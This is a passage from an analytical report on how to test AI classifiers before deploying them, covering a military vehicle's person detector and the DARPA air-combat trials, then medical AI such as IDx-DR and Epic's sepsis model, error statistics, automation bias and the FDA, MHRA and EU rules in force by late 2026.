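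The team can also compare results in conditions where failures are common. Suppose the simulator predicts that the detector misses 20% of half-hidden people at dusk, but the detector misses 30 in 100 staged encounters. The 95% confidence interval for the real miss rate runs from about 21% to 40%, so the simulator probably underestimates it. After correcting the simulator, the team should predict the results of a new set of encounters before running them, because almost any simulator can be adjusted to match results its designers have already seen.

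The UK ministry warns that AI may respond to different features of an image than people do, so teams have to check how synthetic data affects the model as well as whether it looks realistic. For example, simulated grass might look real to a soldier but have a regular texture that makes people easier for the detector to find. Running the detector on real and simulated images of the same scene and comparing its scores would help to reveal this.

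Even an imperfect simulator is useful for finding weaknesses, which the team can then reproduce on the range.

### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is a well-known example of moving from simulation to real trials. In a preliminary contest in August 2020, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Five wins would support only a 45% upper bound on the chance of losing the next fight, and all five were against the same pilot. The simulator also gave the software its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to work out from its sensors.

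Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI software flew on 21 test flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16, eventually against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take control, but did not need to during the dogfights. Even if all 21 flights had been free of failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure would be 13% per flight. That bound also assumes the software stayed the same, but its developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code during the testing.

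This was a good research programme because it showed that software could control a real fighter at close range and that engineers could revise the software quickly between flights. It was not designed to measure the rate of rare failures. Because the software was trained mainly by reinforcement learning, the manual's procedures would not cover such a system if the department decided to buy it.

### Fielding in stages

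The army can collect more evidence by using the vehicle in real operations while extra safeguards limit the harm. In the example plan below, each bound is based only on encounters from its own stage.

| Stage | Safeguards | Clean encounters needed | Upper bound at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed range | Dummies and barriers | 60 | 4.9% |
| Escorted journeys | Driver on board and automatic brake | 598 | 0.5% |
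| Limited routes | Remote operator and automatic brake | 2,995 | 0.1% |

When the escorted journeys begin, the detector might still miss 4.9% of people, or about 29 in 598 encounters. If the driver were the only safeguard and failed to react to 1 in 100 of those misses, the expected number of strikes would be about 0.29. The army's overall limit allows 0.003 strikes in that many encounters.

The team can greatly reduce the risk by pausing at the first miss. The stage then has at most one miss and at most 0.01 expected strikes. The automatic brake, which fails once in 1,000 demands, lowers that limit to 0.00001 if it and the driver fail independently. But the pause works only if somebody notices the miss, even when the driver or the brake prevents harm, so staff have to review each day's recordings before the vehicle goes out again.

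Each stage must use a frozen version of the detector, in conditions that resemble those of the next stage.

### Faster fielding or more testing

Senior defence figures in the UK and US want to adopt artificial intelligence faster. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to Ministry of Defence staff, the defence secretary and other leaders argue that Britain will lose its advantage unless it adopts AI faster than its adversaries. They point to Ukraine's experience and have set up a taskforce to field AI quickly, including swarms of uncrewed systems. The US Department of War (2026) has chosen seven "pace-setting projects", including one to discover, test and scale new ways of fighting with AI. The project leaders have aggressive timelines and report monthly to the deputy secretary, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial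 Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

The argument for this is serious because delay also harms people, as soldiers keep driving trucks that an uncrewed vehicle could replace. By the time a long test ends, the certified model may also be out of date. The British letter mentions AI capabilities doubling every four months, but that figure seems to describe general-purpose models, and a camera-based person detector may not improve at the same rate.

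Revised US targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

Those who want more testing can reply that every copy of a learned model has the same faults. A detector that fails to detect people lying down endangers them near all 500 vehicles that use it, whereas a careless driver endangers only the people near one truck. An enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it across the whole fleet on the same day. Soldiers may also stop using a system after a few bad accidents, in which case rushing it into service gains nothing.

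The best choice depends on what the next test costs and what it could prevent. Suppose the army runs 1,000 supply missions a month, each with 20 encounters, and ambushes kill one crew member every two months. If the army replaces the trucks after the 60-encounter trial and the detector really misses 4.9% of people, the vehicles would hit about one person a month, even with a brake that independently fails once in 1,000 demands. If it waits for 598 clean encounters, the corresponding figure is 0.1 a month.

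One vehicle could drive those 598 encounters in about eight working days. The delay would cost roughly 0.13 lives from ambushes, and could prevent up to 0.9 strikes in every month that followed. Here the longer test is clearly worth doing. Testing to 5 misses in 100,000 would take about 6,000 hours of driving, and a delay of several months could easily cost more lives than it saved. (The comparison also treats the deaths of soldiers and of bystanders as equal, which the law and the public may not.)

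Frequent retesting also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck, so leaders who get monthly progress updates should ask how many versions failed.

Official policy seeks both speed and assurance. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, US national security agencies must adopt AI faster and ensure that it is reliable, robust and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). A Senate bill would require "deliberate steps to ensure accuracy" in autonomous weapons (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). The British leaders plan to work with the government's AI Security Institute on ways to rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier, for any task.

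Preparation usually delays a test like the vehicle's more than computing time does, though faster evaluation would still be welcome. Someone has to find out how often people lie beside tracks at dusk, stage or record the encounters, and establish the right answer for each one. This work differs for every task, so a general evaluation service could not do it in advance.

It also requires a buyer who can tell good evidence from bad. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, finds that recent reforms have sped up British procurement but not necessarily dealt with what is unusual about AI. It recommends giving the Ministry of Defence enough expertise to be an "intelligent customer", rewriting contracts to suit AI, and developing a market of trusted suppliers and assurance firms. Each of the ministry's major organisations has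 now appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Those officers will still need testers who can explain why a detector with a perfect score in 60 encounters could still miss one person in 25.

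## Healthcare: clinical evidence and the regulators

A hospital can usually collect test cases faster than an army, because patients arrive every day and specialists can examine the same patients as the classifier. Medical researchers also have established measures of diagnostic error and strict rules for trials. IDx-DR is an example of how both work. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness, and tells the clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the images.

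### How medicine states an error rate

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly identifies, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. If each demand is a patient who has the disease, the failure probability per demand is one minus the sensitivity. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for IDx-DR.

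A patient with a positive result wants to know something else, namely the chance of actually having the disease. This is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), and it depends on the prevalence π, the share of tested people who have the disease:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the chance that a person with a negative result is healthy. With the figures from the trial, 10,000 tests would give these results.

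| Prevalence | Cases found | Cases missed | Unnecessary referrals | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,744 | 256 | 744 | 70% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 436 | 64 | 884 | 33% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 87 | 13 | 921 | 9% | 99.9% |

The software is the same in every row, but at 1% prevalence more than nine in ten referrals are unnecessary. The NPV in that row is high mainly because so few people are ill.

The table assumes sensitivity does not change with prevalence, which is often untrue because severe disease is easier to detect. IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 people with sight-threatening retinopathy (97%), but 136 of the 160 with milder disease (85%). A clinic that sees mostly early cases should expect lower sensitivity than the trial reported.

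Measured sensitivity also depends on how disease is defined. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a Dutch study in which three specialists graded patients' images by two sets of criteria. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% by one set and 68% by the other.

Models that give a probability instead of a yes or no also need good calibration, meaning that the predicted risks match the actual frequencies. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it doubles every risk. The AUROC measures only ranking, so it would not reveal this error, but a hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would treat too many people.

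### The IDx-DR trial

The trial took place in 2017 at ten primary care practices in the US and enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on the design. An outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied IDx access to the software and the results until the data were final. Existing staff at the practices took the photographs after four hours of training.

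Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three experienced readers graded them by majority vote without seeing the software's answers. Even these readers missed some disease. A separate scan found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, but the readers had identified only 6 of them from the photographs. (IDx-DR flagged 16.)

Abràmoff and colleagues decided in advance that their trial would succeed only if it showed sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, each with a one-sided error of 2.5%. They needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without it to have at least an 85% chance of success if the true sensitivity was 85% and the true specificity 82.5%. When too few people with the disease had enrolled, a statistician who could not see the results activated a planned change to recruit people with poorly controlled blood sugar.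 The plan included a correction for any distortion this caused in specificity.

| Measure | Count | Reported estimate | 95% interval | Value to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% after correction | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% |
| Readable images | 819 of 852 | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% | None stated |

The system clearly passed, and the trial shows a sensitivity above 75%, and probably above 80%. Abràmoff and colleagues say that sensitivity exceeded an endpoint of 85%. The estimate did, but its interval extends down to 81.8%, and a system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find at least 173 of 198 cases about a fifth of the time. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people with the disease, and more than 9,000 participants at this trial's prevalence, to have an 85% chance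 of showing that it exceeds 85%.

The software rejected the images of 33 people as too poor to read, and 10 of these people had the disease. If clinics refer everyone with unreadable images, sensitivity is 88% (183 of 208) and the uncorrected specificity falls from 89.5% to 86.3%. If clinics send those people home, sensitivity falls to 83%. A claim about the system therefore has to specify what staff do when the software cannot read someone's images.

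Another 40 people lacked a complete expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%), and the whole interval was still above the 75% that the trial had to rule out. Few trials of classifiers do this calculation, which is a good way to keep missing data from inflating a result.

The results by patient group offer limited reassurance. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but only 231 of the 819 people analysed were Black. If about 56 of them had the disease and true sensitivity was ten percentage points lower for Black participants, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting the difference.

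Black participants were also twice as likely as white participants to be excluded from the analysis because of unreadable images or missing gradings (34 of 265, compared with 34 of 557). The researchers report no significant difference by race between the people they could and could not analyse, although a simple comparison of the two rates gives a p-value of about 0.001. Results by group should therefore include how often the system gives no usable answer.

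An almost identical version of the system had achieved 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test. Sensitivity then fell to 87%, which Abràmoff and colleagues attribute to better reference images, less experienced photographers and a less selective group of patients. A hospital that had planned for the laboratory figure would have expected to miss 3 cases in 100 instead of 13.

### A sepsis model that did not transfer

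Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quick treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

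Michigan's result was not just bad luck. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients or stays and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The average across hospitals is therefore a poor guide to performance at the next one.

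*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the poor results. The first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, but doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Earlier evaluations also used outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria, and the model did not generalise well.

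Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, starting when each system began using it. To compare the sites, they chose the score threshold at each one that would flag 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

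| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across these sites. But the differences between hospitals remain large. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss well over 40% of its cases. MetroHealth has the best AUROC and specificity, but its PPV is lower than Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth.

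The 60% also leaves out patients the model never had a chance to flag. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. With those cases included, the model flags only about 42% of all sepsis cases in time.

The result also depends on whether patients or scores are counted. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. At Michigan, about one in eight flagged patients developed sepsis during the stay, but only about one in 69 high scores came in the four hours before sepsis began. The second rate applies to a nurse who checks the patient after every high score. Hospitals can reduce this workload by silencing repeat alerts for some hours.

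This study was prospective, but it was weaker than the IDx-DR trial in two ways. The researchers chose each threshold from the same data they used to evaluate it, and the definition of sepsis depended partly on what doctors did. A patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do both. Early treatment after an alert could also prevent sepsis, so a useful alert would count as a false one.

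By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### From accuracy to benefit

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment than they would otherwise have had. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. They also cite studies in which eye specialists found between 33% and 73% of cases by looking into the eye. So even if IDx-DR doesn't outperform the best specialists, it could prevent blindness by reaching people who never see one.

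Suppose, with partly invented figures, that 1,000 people have retinopathy. If half of them see a specialist who finds 73% of cases, 365 learn that they need treatment. If primary care practices instead test 900 of the 1,000 with IDx-DR, they refer 785. But if only half of those go to the appointment, 392 reach a specialist, just 27 more than the 365 found without the software. Raising the software's sensitivity from 87% to 95% would bring another 35 people to a specialist, while raising attendance from 50% to 80% would bring another 235. An accuracy study would measure only the improvement in sensitivity.

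The best way to measure benefit is to assign patients at random to care with or without the AI and compare their outcomes. The MASAI trial did this with about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. In one group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group.

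The ratio of these rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI reduced such cancers, but it makes an increase of more than about a fifth unlikely. Screening with AI also had higher sensitivity (80.5% compared with 73.8%) and the same specificity. The trial tested radiologists and software working together in one country, so a hospital that used the same software to replace both radiologists could not rely on these results.

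### Doctors who rely on the output

When a doctor makes the final decision, the error rate that matters is the combined rate of the doctor and the software. Suppose the classifier in the hospital's screening programme misses 8 cases in 100 and a doctor alone misses 10 in 100. If both examine every scan, either can refer the patient, and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.8 in 100.

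That figure is too optimistic, partly because the same scans are hard for both the doctor and the classifier, and partly because the doctor sees the classifier's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%.

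Those figures measure exact ratings, not missed cancers, but they show how much the calculation could change. If doctors catch 46% of the cases that the classifier misses, the pair misses 4.3 in 100, and if they catch 20%, it misses 6.4. The programme would still miss fewer cases than the classifier alone, but the second reader would provide far less protection than if the pair missed only 0.8. As with the vehicle's brake, the hospital should test the doctors on cases that the classifier got wrong, mixed with ordinary ones.

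Too little reliance is also harmful. If only 13% of a sepsis model's alerts are correct, nurses will probably start to dismiss them. If a model flags 60% of sepsis cases but staff act on only half of those correct alerts, it leads to timely treatment in only 30% of cases. Lowering the alert threshold to raise sensitivity could then backfire, because the extra false alerts might make staff ignore even more of the correct ones.

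The influence can also be helpful. The Spanish tool NaIA-RD helps general practitioners screen for retinopathy. The review that described the Dutch results also covers a before-and-after study of this tool in more than 42,000 patients, in which the doctors' sensitivity rose while their specificity stayed high. The study did not assign patients at random, so other changes over the same period may explain some of the improvement.

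### What regulators ask for in late 2026

Regulators have produced many documents on medical AI, but some of the most discussed ones impose no duties yet.

| Document or law | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Evidence and monitoring over a device's whole life | Draft since January 2025 |
| FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans | Updates after authorisation | Final |
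| FDA request for comment on performance in use | How to measure performance after release | For discussion only |
| FDA paper on generative AI devices | Testing and monitoring of systems with open-ended outputs | For discussion only |
| UK National Commission report | Future rules for AI in healthcare | Recommendations, with no government response yet |
| EU AI Act | Extra duties for high-risk AI, including many medical devices | Law, with those duties postponed |

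The FDA's 67-page draft guidance on device software (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*) calls for developers to test on representative populations, address bias and monitor performance after release, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. The final version was on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

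Predetermined change control plans are the agreed plans that would let developers retrain the screening classifier for a new scanner without a new application. The FDA completed its guidance on them in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*) and issued another final version in August 2025. The later version explains how the FDA reviews plans in each of its main authorisation routes and when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

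The agency's work on performance in use is less advanced. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* explicitly proposes no policy. The agency asks about performance measures, data sources, the events that should trigger a response, and how people interact with the AI, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Asking about interaction seems right, because doctors can become more or less willing to question a model even when its accuracy stays constant.

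Generative AI produces text or other open-ended output, which is harder to score as right or wrong. FDA (2026) suggests testing such devices roughly as medical schools test doctors, with benchmarks followed by "clinical confirmation" that the device performs as intended. This confirmation could range from a test on past patient data to a randomised trial, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One reason the agency gives is that nobody can test every possible input, but a random sample of real conversations can be used to bound the failure rate without doing so. Deciding which answers count as failures and finding enough experts to judge them is harder.

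The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The argument for this is that patients would get useful devices sooner and real use would provide evidence that no trial could. But monitoring protects patients only if it finds errors quickly, so this approach would be reasonable for a device whose errors staff notice within a day, and much less so for one that screens for slow-growing cancers. The FDA's paper has attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

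In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is still considering what its rules for AI devices should be. It set up an independent commission, whose call for evidence drew 761 responses. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, though dissatisfied people may be more likely to respond.

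The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a staged approach in which new models would first work under close supervision, like learner drivers, and gain fuller authorisation as they are shown to be safe in use. Manufacturers would face continuous monitoring, the public could look up safety problems with each device, and the MHRA would have stronger powers. The approach resembles the army's plan for its supply vehicle and needs the same details, such as how many patients each stage requires and how many errors would end that stage. The government will respond separately.

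EU law requires clinical evidence for medical devices and follow-up after sale. Independent assessors called notified bodies must approve all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. IDx-DR, for example, is on the European market as a class IIa device, the lower of the two medium-risk classes, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. The AI Act treats AI devices that need this approval as high-risk and adds duties on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, manufacturers mainly have to satisfy the device rules.

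None of these documents sets a minimum sensitivity for all devices. This is sensible, because a missed case of early retinopathy does less harm than a missed case of sepsis. But it means much depends on the evidence each manufacturer and its regulator agree on.

### What authorisation certifies

For IDx-DR, authorisation means that a fixed version passed an agreed test in adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The authorisation doesn't cover other eye diseases. Six people in the trial with signs of possible glaucoma received a negative result, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had the disease. Someone who hears that "the eye test was clear" could easily think it ruled out other eye diseases too.

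Many authorised devices have much less public evidence behind them. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 devices that the FDA had authorised and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%. Researchers had tested 148 prospectively, only 22 of them in randomised trials. Some of the 226 may still have been tested, because manufacturers may have given the FDA data that they never published, but hospitals often can't check the evidence themselves.

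Most AI medical devices reach the US market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, which may not require a new clinical trial. Results by patient group are scarce. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) found that only 3.6% of 692 devices had public summaries that reported the race or ethnicity of the people tested.

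Recalls give some idea of what authorisation misses. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 authorised devices (about 6%) to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The 6% figure is not an estimate of how many devices are unsafe, because a recall can be for a minor software fault, and a device may have no recalls only because its users never check its answers.

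Hospitals also build their own models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

Even after a regulator approves a device, a hospital can run a small test before relying on it. If specialists examine 250 consecutive patients and find the disease in 50, and the device detects 44 of those cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 76% to 95%. That interval is too wide to show whether the device performs slightly worse than in its trial, but it would rule out a failure as large as that of the first sepsis model at Michigan.
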